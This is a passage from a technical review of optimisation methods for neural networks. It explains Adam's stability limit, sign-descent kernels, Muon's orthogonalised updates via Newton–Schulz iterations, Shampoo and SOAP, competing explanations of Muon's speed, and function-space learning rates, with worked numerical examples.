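For γ = 10, the condition number of J Jᵀ is about 402, and no positive scaling of the individual weights lowers it. A block-diagonal Gauss–Newton step, with one block per network, gives the kernel diag(1, 2), whose condition number is 2. The weights within the temperature block have to move in a coordinated way, which diagonal scaling cannot produce.

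Park and colleagues' theorem assumes linearised training, separate networks and one-way coupling. Under these conditions, any fixed diagonal preconditioner needs on the order of γ² steps to reduce the temperature residual. A diagonal preconditioner that changes during training, as Adam's does, still needs on the order of γ steps, while block Gauss–Newton needs a number of steps that does not grow with γ. Across 222 experiments on four systems, only SOAP combined with a rule for balancing the loss terms kept the drop in accuracy bounded as coupling strengthened. The four systems are small scientific problems, and the theorem does not establish how often language models have errors of this kind.

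### Oscillation and the stability limit

Sign updates with a fixed learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum, because a weight closer than η/2 to its best value moves past it and ends up further away. In the original axes of the example, the oscillation in the shared error also keeps the gradient signs from reflecting the contrasting error, which can remain as large as 10η. Lowering the learning rate during training shrinks both the oscillation and the remaining contrasting error.

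Adam's limit is easiest to find by treating v as constant for a short time, which is reasonable because v changes much more slowly than m. The step is then linear in the gradients, and the kernel is J D⁻¹ Jᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of √v + ε. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) attributes this kernel description of Adam to a 2026 survey by Kopaničáková and Riccietti. D still depends on past errors, so the nonlinearity remains but acts more slowly.

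With D held fixed, training is stable while the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹∇²L, the preconditioned sharpness, stays below

2(1 + β₁) / (η(1 − β₁))

For β₁ = 0.9 this threshold is 38/η, compared with 2/η for gradient descent. Under the squared loss with small residuals, the preconditioned sharpness is approximately the largest eigenvalue of J D⁻¹ Jᵀ, divided by n if the loss is an average. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2022 that full-batch Adam raises the preconditioned sharpness to the threshold and holds it there, as Regis and Chewi (2026) recount in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*.

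Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, explain how a feedback loop regulates the step size. For a single weight θ with loss ½θ², RMSProp without ε multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v at each step, where η is the learning rate and v is the running average of squared gradients. If η/√v is above 2, θ grows in magnitude and v grows with it, which lowers η/√v. If η/√v is below 2, θ shrinks and v decays, which raises it again. The two effects balance when θ alternates between η/2 and −η/2. With Adam's momentum at β₁ = 0.9, the corresponding cycle is 19 times smaller, between η/38 and −η/38. They prove versions of this for quadratic losses, including some with momentum, and for general losses without momentum.

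The loop regulates Fong and Yang's active curvature, which is the curvature along the preconditioned gradient, more closely than it regulates the preconditioned sharpness. When they trained a ResNet on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the active curvature stayed near its critical value of 2, while the preconditioned sharpness was well above its threshold for long periods, especially without momentum. For the squared loss without momentum, and with J roughly constant over the step, the active curvature equals the squared distance the outputs move divided by the first-order drop in the loss. At 2, the second-order term cancels that drop, so the step doesn't reduce the loss.

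Near that value, consecutive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed these reversals in fully connected networks, ResNets, vision transformers, recurrent networks and GPT-2 medium. Averaging the weights over several steps removed much of the oscillation and often gave a lower loss. The reversals could help explain why Best McKay and colleagues found that Adam's individual steps were poorly aligned with the residual even while the error kept falling.

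The loop also gives Adam more freedom than gradient descent, which must move to weights with lower sharpness once sharpness passes 2/η. Regis and Chewi point out that RMSProp can instead raise v, which shortens the steps along the sharp directions. In their runs, the raw sharpness continued to rise while the preconditioned sharpness stayed at its limit. They also built a continuous-time model that follows the midpoint of two consecutive weight settings and the size of the jump between them. For eight optimisers, including Adam, it tracked real training much more closely than a model without oscillations.

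### Kernels for adaptive methods

Since the ordinary NTK does not apply, researchers have proposed replacements. Malladi and colleagues derived one for sign descent on a single example at a time. The *asymmetric SignGD kernel* between inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′))

The kernel for sign descent is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), where f is the network's output and the gradients are taken with respect to its parameters. Swapping the inputs can change its value. If the gradients at x and x′ are (3, 1) and (1, 0), then K(x, x′) is 3 and K(x′, x) is 1. Malladi and colleagues proved that if sign descent trains a network in the kernel regime with batches of one, a step on x′ with learning rate η changes the output at x by −η K(x, x′) times the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to the output at x′.

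Malladi and colleagues tested the kernel on 14 text-classification tasks, with the language model RoBERTa-base and 16 or 64 training examples per label. A prompt turned each task into filling in a missing word. On 12 of the 14 tasks, predictions from a gradient-based kernel were about as accurate as fine-tuning, and on 8 fine-tuning also met their criteria for the kernel regime. On film-review sentiment (SST-2) with 64 examples per label, fine-tuning with Adam reached 89.3 per cent and the asymmetric kernel 88.9. On question types (TREC) the figures were 92.6 and 21.0, while a symmetric variant with signs on both sides reached 82.0. They attribute the asymmetric kernel's low TREC score to the prompt, which was only a colon, and to the unusual solver that an asymmetric kernel needs. With prompts, plain gradient descent came within 4 points of Adam, so these tasks provide little evidence about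 why Adam is faster elsewhere.

In the two-parameter example, single-example sign steps can never shrink the contrasting error. Each training input has two positive entries that add up to 2, so every entry of the kernel is 2 and each step moves both weights by the same amount in the same direction. Full-batch sign descent removed the error in five steps because the two gradients partly cancelled before the sign was taken. Yang and Littwin make the general point that full-batch sign descent is not equivalent to many tiny single-example sign steps, whereas for gradient descent the two agree in the limit of small steps.

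The nonlinear operator of Yang and Littwin covers any batch size. They proved that under the neural tangent scaling, as the width goes to infinity, the outputs follow

f_{t+1} − f_t = −η 𝒦(∇_f L at every step up to t)

where 𝒦 is a fixed function that depends on the architecture and the optimiser. For Adam it needs the whole history of loss slopes, because m and v do. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and update rules, so it covers Adam with ε above zero but not the exact sign function or ReLU. As with the NTK, the network learns no features in this limit.

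In the usual parameterisation, only the starting weights scale with width. Yang and Littwin also note that, at the largest stable learning rate in this parameterisation, wide networks trained by gradient descent are in the kernel regime, while those trained by Adam or sign descent learn features. They suggest this may contribute to Adam's success.

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, changed Adam to recover an ordinary kernel. The modified rule, ADAM*, trains only the last layer and replaces v with its average over all the features feeding each output. Sernau proved that the trained model is then a sum over past examples of the plain last-layer kernel times the loss slope, with an extra factor for each example and output that accounts for momentum and adaptive scaling. ADAM* therefore changes the step size for each output but, unlike Adam when the axes are favourable, cannot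 speed up the kernel's weak directions relative to its strong ones.

In a six-layer transformer trained on web text, replacing the feed-forward layers with an ordinary NTK gave a higher loss than using standard layers with frozen features. The ADAM* kernel's loss closely matched that of the frozen layers. This result supports Sernau's claim that part of the NTK's weakness comes from imitating gradient descent, although it tests only frozen features. It also fits Maes and colleagues' finding that weights leading into the same neuron hardly need separate scales.

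*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) proves that full-batch Adam reduces the loss at an exponential rate in sufficiently wide networks, for any fixed β₁ and β₂ below 1. The theorem restricts the learning rate and the damping constant ε, and it shows no speed-up from momentum. The restriction on ε makes sense because when ε is much larger than √v, dividing by √v + ε is close to dividing by a constant. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, which can settle at a minimum without lowering its learning rate.

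## Muon and Shampoo: limiting how much each layer's output can change

Adam gives each weight its own scale, but the weights of a layer act together. A weight matrix W turns the layer's input h into the output Wh, so an update ΔW changes that output by ΔW h. The length of the change obeys

‖ΔW h‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖h‖

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the spectral norm of ΔW, which equals its largest singular value. Limiting this one number therefore limits how far the layer's output can move for every input of a given length. Muon ("momentum orthogonalised by Newton–Schulz"), which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a step close to the one that lowers the loss most under such a limit.

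### The steepest update under a spectral-norm limit

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, arranged in the shape of W, with singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ. To first order, an update changes the loss by the sum of the entrywise products of G and ΔW. In terms of the singular values σ_i and the singular vectors u_i and v_i, this sum is

⟨G, ΔW⟩ = Σ_i σ_i u_iᵀ ΔW v_i

Suppose the spectral norm of ΔW is at most η. Each v_i has length 1, so ΔW v_i has length at most η, and u_iᵀ ΔW v_i cannot be below −η. The whole sum therefore cannot be below −η Σσ_i, and the update

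ΔW = −η UVᵀ

reaches that value. It keeps the gradient's singular vectors and sets its nonzero singular values to 1 before scaling by the learning rate. The matrix UVᵀ is the polar factor of G, and researchers call the replacement of G by UVᵀ orthogonalisation. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, show that the argument extends to a network in which every layer has its own limit. The best update for each layer is then its own polar factor, whatever the other layers do.

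If the gradient is diag(10, 0.1) and each method's update is scaled to spectral norm 1, gradient descent's update is diag(1, 0.01), which lowers the loss by 10 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.001 to first order. Muon's update is diag(1, 1), which lowers it by 10.1. Muon lowers the loss by only about 1 per cent more, but moves the weights 100 times as far in the direction with the smaller gradient.

The first-order gain can be much larger when there are many weak directions. With one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, gradient descent lowers the loss by 19.9 and Muon by 109. According to *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?* (2026), transformer updates often have a few dominant directions and many weak ones that may still matter for learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) observes that gradient descent tends to learn a strong direction fully before starting on the next.

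As well as limiting the largest output change, Muon raises the smallest. In the two-by-two example, gradient descent changes the layer's output on the input (0, 1) by 0.01, while Muon changes it by 1. If G is square and invertible, UVᵀ preserves the length of every vector, so Muon changes the layer's output by exactly η‖h‖ on every input h, the most the limit allows.

### Newton–Schulz iterations

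Computing a singular value decomposition for every layer at every step would take too long. Muon approximates the polar factor using only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. It first adds the current gradient to a decaying sum of past gradients and divides the result by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It then repeats the following step five times:

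X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 XXᵀX + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

If X = USVᵀ, then XXᵀX = US³Vᵀ. The step therefore leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. For the gradient diag(10, 0.1), the two singular values change as follows.

| Iterations | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
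| 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

The two values end up almost equal, though neither is 1. The classical iteration, x ← 1.5x − 0.5x³, converges to 1, but it multiplies a small singular value by only about 1.5 per step, so five steps would raise the weak direction from 0.01 to only 0.076. According to a comment in Jordan's code, which Moonshot AI (2025) adapted, the tuned coefficients make small values grow as fast as possible, but the iteration no longer converges exactly to 1.

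Even so, five steps multiply a small singular value by at most about 485, so one that starts at 0.0001 ends near 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes this as the method's key limitation, but leaving these values small may help. *HTMuon* (2026) found that the five-step version had lower validation loss than exact orthogonalisation on language models of 60 and 135 million parameters. The proposed reason is that very small singular values mostly contain noise. However, both versions used the same learning rate, and the exact one might have done better with a different rate.

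These multiplications make each Muon step slower than an AdamW step. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz* (2026), Muon still reaches a given loss sooner because it needs fewer steps. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a roughly twofold gain in training efficiency over AdamW for language models with billions of parameters.

### Shampoo and SOAP

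Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, keeps two running sums for each weight matrix, L = Σ GGᵀ and R = Σ GᵀG, and updates the weights by

ΔW = −η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

If L and R are computed from only the current gradient, then L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. Multiplying the gradient by L^(−1/4) on the left and R^(−1/4) on the right gives UVᵀ, which is Muon's update. Muon is therefore Shampoo without the accumulated history in L and R, and it needs less memory because it doesn't store them. For a layer of 768 by 3,072 weights, L and R together have about 10 million entries, about four times as many as the layer itself.

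SOAP takes the eigenvectors of L and R as axes and runs Adam along them. For a single gradient, G in these axes is the diagonal matrix of its singular values. Adam's first step replaces each nonzero entry with its sign, and rotating back gives UVᵀ again.

The methods behave more differently over longer runs, especially when gradients are noisy. SOAP, like Adam, takes shorter steps where the gradient fluctuates a lot between batches. Muon moves the singular values of the averaged gradient towards 1 regardless of how much it fluctuated. This difference seems to matter. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Frans, Abbeel and Levine on transformer language models, in which methods that adapt to these fluctuations, including SOAP, outperformed counterparts that do not, including Muon.

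### Is it the limit on output change?

If Muon is fast because it takes the steepest step under a limit on output change, then breaking the limit or changing the step should slow it down. Convolutional layers provide one test. They slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across an image, and standard Muon flattens the kernel into a matrix before orthogonalising it. Boissin and colleagues point out that this does not orthogonalise the convolution itself, so a layer's output can change by more than η‖h‖. They built a corrected version, Conv-NS, and compared its validation accuracy with that of standard Muon.

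| Test | Standard Muon | Conv-NS | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 epochs | 94.02% | 93.98% | 91.25% |
| ImageNet, 30 epochs | 74.82% | 74.53% | 70.25% |
| ImageNet, 1 epoch | 54.05% | 52.95% | 30.47% |

The correction did not help, and more exact orthogonalisation could lower accuracy. In one-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy peaked at 87.56 per cent with 10 Conv-NS iterations and fell to 85.13 per cent with 100.

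This evidence against the output-change explanation is weaker than it looks. A three-by-three kernel uses each pixel at most nine times, so flattening loosens the limit by a factor of at most √9 = 3. Conv-NS does not solve the original steepest-descent problem exactly either. As Boissin and colleagues note, with a fixed kernel size, requiring every singular value of the convolution to equal 1 is stricter than requiring it to be at most 1.

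Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, tested the steepest-step part more directly. They prove that a steepest step under any norm that depends only on singular values must preserve the order of the gradient's singular values, so a strong gradient direction never gets a smaller step than a weak one. Their optimiser Kaon replaces the singular values with pseudo-random numbers, yet it closely matched Muon on a GPT-2-style language model.

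They also tested updates of the form (GGᵀ)^(−c) G, where c = 0 is gradient descent and c = ½ is Muon. The best values of c were above ½, which gives larger steps to directions where the gradient is weak than to those where it is strong. At c = ⅔, the gradient diag(10, 0.1) produces an update proportional to diag(0.22, 1). Scaled to spectral norm 1, this update lowers the loss by 2.25 to first order, less than a quarter of Muon's 10.1. But such updates trained the language model about as well.

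So Muon's speed does not depend on taking the steepest step. The limit itself may still matter, because Kaon's updates also stay within it. Kaon's recurrence, x ← 4.1x(1 − x²)², never produces a value above 1.174, and the algorithm divides the result by 1.175, which keeps it below 1.

### Is it implicit curvature?

Muon's update can also be written as −η (GGᵀ)^(−1/2) G, which multiplies the gradient G on the left by a preconditioner. K-FAC uses preconditioners on both sides, B⁻¹GA⁻¹, where A is the average of h hᵀ over the layer's inputs and B approximates the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (Du and Su, 2026) shows how orthogonalisation can substitute for B⁻¹.

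Let D = W − W*, where W* is a nearby minimum. Under K-FAC's quadratic model of the loss, G = BDA, so GA⁻¹ = BD. Du and Su assume that DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, which means that the remaining error favours no output direction. D is then a multiple of a matrix O with orthonormal rows. Because B is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the polar factor of BO is O itself. The update

ΔW = −η polar(GA⁻¹)

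therefore points straight at W*, and the optimiser never needs to estimate B. Du and Su call this method Newton–Muon. It reduces to Muon when A is a multiple of the identity, so on this account Muon corrects for the output-side curvature and ignores the input side.

In the two-parameter example, Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent and has the same trouble reducing the contrasting error. The model has one output, so its gradient, (4.2, 3.8), is a matrix with one row and one singular value, and orthogonalisation only rescales it. Multiplying the gradient by A⁻¹ first turns it into a multiple of (6, −4), and a step of length 7.2 in the opposite direction reaches the exact solution, (−6, 4).

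Du and Su tested Newton–Muon by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 3.25 billion tokens. It reached Muon's final validation loss in 6 per cent fewer steps. Each step took 1.8 per cent longer, so it took about 4 per cent less time overall.

In a quadratic problem where one input direction is κ times as strong as the rest, the bounds for gradient descent and Muon grow in proportion to κ, while the bound for Newton–Muon does not depend on it. Du and Su found that the input matrices of real language models are very badly conditioned, so the quadratic model would suggest a much larger saving than the observed 6 per cent. Damping may be part of the reason for the difference, because they add 0.2 times the average eigenvalue to A before inverting it, which leaves the weakest input directions almost uncorrected.

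Ma and colleagues proved that Muon does not slow down with κ in a different problem, finding a matrix X such that XXᵀ equals a given target matrix, where κ is the ratio of the target's largest to smallest nonzero eigenvalue. They studied Muon without momentum and with exact orthogonalisation. They assumed that X has at least as many columns as rows and starts as a multiple of a matrix with orthonormal rows, and that the learning rate halves at every step. Under these conditions, 18 steps reduce the error to a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue for any κ. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ. For sign descent, they constructed cases that take at least (κ − 1)/4 steps, or 250 when κ is 1,000. They also proved that Muon has a similar advantage when training a linear transformer that learns from examples in its input.

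The two results are compatible. In the factorisation problem, the imbalance is between separate singular directions of the gradient, and Muon moves the weights equally far along each. In Du and Su's problem, strong and weak input directions are mixed within a single singular direction, so orthogonalisation cannot separate them.

Another argument is that Muon's implicit preconditioner can share the structure of the Hessian. When a layer's Hessian is split into blocks, one for each pair of output units, the blocks that pair a unit with itself dominate. Deng, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?* that the preconditioner has this structure when GGᵀ is nearly diagonal. They prove for four simple models with random starting weights that the diagonal entries of the average GGᵀ outgrow the others as the hidden layers widen,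 and measure the same trend in three families of language models.

A shared structure does not by itself make Muon faster. In the matrix-factorisation model, the average GGᵀ approaches a multiple of the identity, and Deng and colleagues note that the preconditioner then only rescales the gradient uniformly. Muon would then behave like gradient descent with a normalised step. Their theorems also cover only the start of training.

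Some results count against the curvature explanation, or at least limit it. Full Gauss–Newton needed far fewer steps than Muon in tests by Abreu and colleagues, so Muon captures at most part of the curvature. In *Muon Meets Mamba*, Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026) trained a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, a language model that uses a state-space layer instead of attention. Muon lowered the condition number of whichever weight matrix it trained. But training the output projection with Muon worked better than training the input projection or both, even though the input projection became better conditioned. This rules out the simple idea that Muon helps by keeping weight matrices well conditioned, but the comparison does not address the curvature of the loss.

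### Is it tolerance of larger learning rates?

In *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that Muon stays stable at learning rates that make gradient descent diverge. Their second-order bound gives gradient descent the usual stability limit of 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness. Muon's limit is 2/λ times the average singular value of the gradient G. For G = diag(10, 0.1), that average is 5.05, so Muon's limit is 10.1/λ, about five times that of gradient descent.

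However, the two learning rates are not directly comparable. At its threshold, gradient descent takes the step diag(20, 0.2)/λ, which is longer than Muon's diag(10.1, 10.1)/λ. If the gradient shrinks a hundredfold, Muon's threshold falls to 0.101/λ, while that of gradient descent stays the same. With the best learning rate for each, the bound also guarantees a smaller drop in the loss for Muon (25.5/λ) than for gradient descent (50/λ). The threshold alone therefore cannot explain why Muon is faster.

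Nguyen and colleagues also give a convergence rate, assuming that the curvature is the Kronecker product of XᵀX and GGᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs. Under this assumption, Muon's rate depends on the square root of GGᵀ's condition number instead of the condition number itself, which for G = diag(10, 0.1) means 100 instead of 10,000. The rate still depends on the inputs' condition number, as in Du and Su's analysis. The result relies heavily on the assumption, which treats the loss as flat in directions where the current gradient is weak.

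Their experiments trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. They used either Muon or gradient descent for the kernels, at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.01, and the same reference optimiser for everything else. At the higher rates, gradient descent diverged within a few steps but Muon did not. However, the two methods take steps of different lengths at the same learning rate. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that orthogonalisation both flattens the singular values and fixes the overall size of the update, and that fixing the size alone could prevent early divergence.

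Shumaylov and colleagues offer a different version of this explanation. In a regression problem with random fixed features, they gave each method the best possible step length at every step. Gradient descent lowered the loss more than orthogonalised updates did, but its best step length varied widely from step to step, whereas the best length for orthogonalised updates stayed almost constant. On this account, Muon's advantage is that one fixed learning rate stays close to ideal throughout training. They found that the regression model approximated GPT-2 poorly, so it is uncertain how far the explanation carries over.

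They also tried removing the top 5 per cent of the gradient's singular values, which should prevent the instability that the largest ones cause. This worked better than gradient descent but not as well as Muon, so suppressing the largest singular values is only part of what Muon does.

### A guarantee through the neural tangent kernel

*Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (Roy and Chakraborty, October 2026) proves that Muon, with momentum and its five tuned Newton–Schulz iterations, can fit training data to any desired accuracy. The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network with one output and fixed random outgoing weights, trained on the squared loss with the whole training set at every step. It assumes that the inputs have length 1 and that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the infinite-width kernel is positive.

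Let n be the number of examples, μ the momentum parameter and δ the allowed probability of failure. If the width is at least of order n⁵/(λ₀⁴δ³) and the learning rate is proportional to (1 − μ)√ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ, Muon reaches a loss of ε within a number of steps of order

n^(3/2) / ((1 − μ) λ₀ √(δε))

The proof uses the kernel K to show that the gradient cannot be small while the residual r is large, because the gradient's squared length is rᵀKr. It also uses the fact that the Newton–Schulz iterations produce an update whose spectral norm is at most 5/4 and whose alignment with the accumulated gradient is at least ⅔ of that gradient's length. Near the starting weights, the accumulated gradient stays close to the current one, so each step reduces the length of the residual by at least a fixed amount until the loss reaches ε.

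The theorem gives no speed-up over gradient descent. Gradient descent takes shorter steps as the gradient shrinks, so with a fixed learning rate its error falls by a constant factor per step, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Muon's steps do not shrink, so with a fixed learning rate η it can only settle within a distance of the minimum proportional to η. Reaching a smaller loss therefore requires a smaller η, and a target loss 100 times smaller multiplies the bound on the number of steps by ten. Ma and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the learning rate during training.

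Momentum worsens the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − μ), although it speeds up gradient descent in a related setting. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the singular values are flat. Roy and Chakraborty note that the proof applies equally to gradient descent with momentum and a normalised step, for which both constants are 1. The bound contains the square of the ratio of these constants, which is (5/4 ÷ ⅔)² for Muon, so its limit on the number of steps is about 3.5 times higher for Muon than for the simpler method.

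The required width is also far beyond practical sizes, at about 2 × 10²⁷ units for a dataset of 20 examples. The step bound for that dataset is 160 million. Roy and Chakraborty trained 30 networks with 64 to 2,000 units, and all reached the target loss of 0.01 in under 730,000 steps. The largest relative change in the kernel averaged 14 per cent at width 64 and 3 per cent at width 2,000, so these runs were close to the kernel regime. The results support the mechanism in the proof but don't show how Muon's speed compares with that of gradient descent.

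More general convergence theorems have the same weakness. *Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (2025) notes that the frameworks that cover Muon also cover Neon, an optimiser that uses a different norm and performs much worse in practice.

### From one layer to the whole network

Muon limits how much one layer's output can change for a fixed input. When all the layers change at once, each layer's input changes too, and later layers can amplify the changes. The earlier hidden unit with weights (1, 1) and its rescaled version with weights (100, 0.01) illustrate this if we treat each weight as a one-by-one layer. Orthogonalising a single number gives its sign, so with η = 0.1 Muon can raise every weight by 0.1. For the input 1, the first unit's output rises from 1 to 1.21, and the second's rises from 1 to 11.01. The second unit's output changes about 48 times as much, even though the limit on each layer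 is the same.

How much a change can grow as it passes through the network depends on the weights. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) bounds the output's sensitivity to the input by a constant times the product of the layers' spectral norms. For twelve layers, that product is 4,096 if each layer has a spectral norm of 2, and about 3.1 if each has a norm of 1.1.

Muon limits the updates, but the weights can still grow. *Muown* (2026) finds that the weight matrices' spectral norms drift during training, mainly because the largest rows change in size, and proposes to control the row sizes separately. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* proves that Muon with weight decay implicitly constrains the spectral norm of each weight matrix. With exact orthogonalisation and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each norm stays below 100 if it starts there. Across twelve layers,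 the product of these limits is 10²⁴, so the constraint barely limits the network as a whole. The modular norm is one attempt to address this by combining the layers' limits according to how strongly each layer affects the output.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions. If Muon works because it limits output change, an update that exceeds the limit should train worse even at its best learning rate. Kaon is a weak test of this because it scrambles singular values only within the limit. A sharper test would multiply a few randomly chosen singular values of Muon's update by ten and leave the rest unchanged. Solving the steepest-step problem exactly for convolutions would also help, since the output-change explanation predicts that the exact solution would beat both standard Muon and Conv-NS.

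One test of the learning-rate explanation would compare Muon with gradient descent in which each layer's update is normalised to a fixed size and each layer's learning rate is tuned separately. If this closes most of the gap between the two methods, flat singular values matter less than constant step sizes. A second test would give both methods the best step length at every step, as Shumaylov and colleagues did in their regression problem. If Muon's advantage comes only from a steady step size, it should disappear in a language model too.

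If Du and Su are right, Muon should help most in layers where the output-side curvature B is very uneven, because orthogonalisation corrects that unevenness. Mamba-2 would be a good test, because Muon's benefit there is concentrated in the output projection. If B were no more uneven in that layer than in the input projection, something other than the unevenness of B would have to explain why Muon helps the output projection more.

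## Measuring and setting the size of output changes during training

Muon's limit applies to each layer separately, so it does not control how far the network's final outputs move. A more direct approach is to measure that movement and adjust the steps accordingly.

### Weight distance and function distance during a run

In 2018 Benjamin and colleagues measured how far networks moved in both parameter space and function space during training. A few hundred examples were enough to estimate the function-space distance, a root-mean-square difference in outputs, to within a few per cent, so measuring it takes little computation.

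In one experiment, a small convolutional network was trained from three random starting points on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In parameter space the three runs started far apart and moved further apart. In function space they started at almost the same point, followed nearly the same path early in training and separated only later. The common starting point makes sense if an untrained classifier gives every class a similar probability whatever its weights.

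In a second experiment, Benjamin and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by gradient descent with momentum. They compared function distance and weight distance between single updates, between epochs and from the starting point. A weight change of a given length usually changed the function more early in training than later. The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell until the test error levelled off, around epoch 60, and then stayed roughly constant, although the weights and the function both kept changing. For most of training, epochs with larger weight changes tended to have smaller function changes.

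Part of the fall in the ratio may come from measuring outputs as predicted probabilities, which respond less and less to changes in the raw scores as a network becomes confident. Batch normalisation and weight decay also affected the ratio, but it changed during training with or without them.

### Penalising movement in function space

Benjamin and colleagues also built an update rule, Hilbert-constrained gradient descent (HCGD), that discourages large function changes. At each step it looks for the Δθ that minimises

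∇Lᵀ Δθ + (λ/N) Σ_i ‖f_{θ+Δθ}(x_i) − f_θ(x_i)‖²

where the x_i are N inputs from a second batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method proposes an ordinary gradient step, then corrects it with a gradient step on the penalty.

For a linear model, one correction multiplies the proposed step by I − c JᵀJ, where c combines λ, N and the correction's own learning rate. In the two-parameter example with c = 0.2, the correction cuts movement along the shared direction to a fifth and keeps 99 per cent of movement along the contrasting direction. The condition number of the kernel falls from 100 to about 20. Repeating the correction until it converges would give a multiple of the natural-gradient step. A single correction therefore roughly approximates natural gradient without a matrix inverse, but it raises the number of passes through the network per step from two to five.

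On CIFAR-10, HCGD did better than gradient descent while the learning rate was high but no better by the end of training. With three times the learning rate, its test accuracy was marginally higher than gradient descent's. On a recurrent network that read scrambled MNIST digits one pixel at a time, HCGD beat gradient descent but not Adam. Adam with the same correction applied to its steps did better than plain Adam.

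A similar penalty can protect what a network has already learned. Benjamin and colleagues trained one network on eight versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently, and penalised changes to its outputs on 1,024 stored examples from earlier versions. This preserved accuracy on the first version better than retraining on the same stored examples or using elastic weight consolidation, which penalises weight movement in proportion to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Synaptic intelligence, another penalty on weight movement, did better still, so measuring change in function space is not always better.

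### The function-space learning rate

The distance between two networks does not show which layer caused the change. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, measure each parameter tensor separately, where a tensor is usually one layer's weight matrix. If an update changes tensor ℓ by ΔW_ℓ, the outputs change to first order by

Δ_ℓ f = J_ℓ ΔW_ℓ

where J_ℓ holds the columns of J that belong to that tensor. The function-space learning rate is the root-mean-square of the entries of Δ_ℓ f.

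These rates measure the size of each contribution but not its direction. In the two-parameter example, the exact solution moves the weights by (−6, 4). If we treat each weight as a separate tensor, the first changes the outputs by (−6.6, −5.4) and the second by (3.6, 4.4), so their rates are 6.03 and 4.02. The two contributions largely cancel, so the total change is (−3, −1), with a root-mean-square of 2.24.

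Computing the rates directly from the definition takes one backward pass per output. Milsom and colleagues trained their transformers on batches of 20 sequences of 256 tokens with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so each batch had about 257 million outputs. Jacobian-vector products would take only one forward pass per tensor, but a large model has hundreds of tensors.

Milsom and colleagues instead use a random projection, which handles all the tensors in one backward pass. They draw an independent standard normal number ω_i for each of the M outputs and combine the outputs into a single number:

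φ = (1/√M) Σ_i ω_i f_i

One backward pass gives the gradient of φ with respect to every tensor. The dot product of the gradient for W_ℓ with the update ΔW_ℓ is Δ_ℓ φ, the change in φ from that update. Because the ω_i are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the cross terms average to zero, and the average of (Δ_ℓ φ)² is exactly the squared function-space learning rate. For example, if the output change is (−3, −1), then Δφ is −(3ω₁ + ω₂)/√2 and its average square is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the function-space learning rate is √5 ≈ 2.24.

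A single draw is very noisy. The standard deviation of (Δ_ℓ φ)² is 1.4 times its average, so estimating the squared rate to within 10 per cent would take about 200 draws. To reduce the noise, Milsom and colleagues split Δ_ℓ φ into one term per weight, Z_ij = ΔW_ij ∂φ/∂W_ij. They assume that the covariances of these terms have the Kronecker structure that K-FAC uses for curvature, with one factor for the rows and one for the columns, which gives

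squared rate ≈ E[Σ_j (Σ_i Z_ij)²] × E[Σ_i (Σ_j Z_ij)²] / E[Σ_ij Z_ij²]

where E is an average over draws. A matrix with 128 rows and 128 columns supplies 128 row sums and 128 column sums per draw instead of one total, and the method only has to store three running averages per matrix.

The assumption can bias the estimate. Suppose the two diagonal terms of a 2 × 2 matrix always equal the same standard normal number and the other two terms are zero. The sum of the terms has an average square of 4, but the formula gives 2 × 2/2 = 2. The formula is exact if all the terms are independent with equal variance, or if all of them are identical.

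### What each layer contributes

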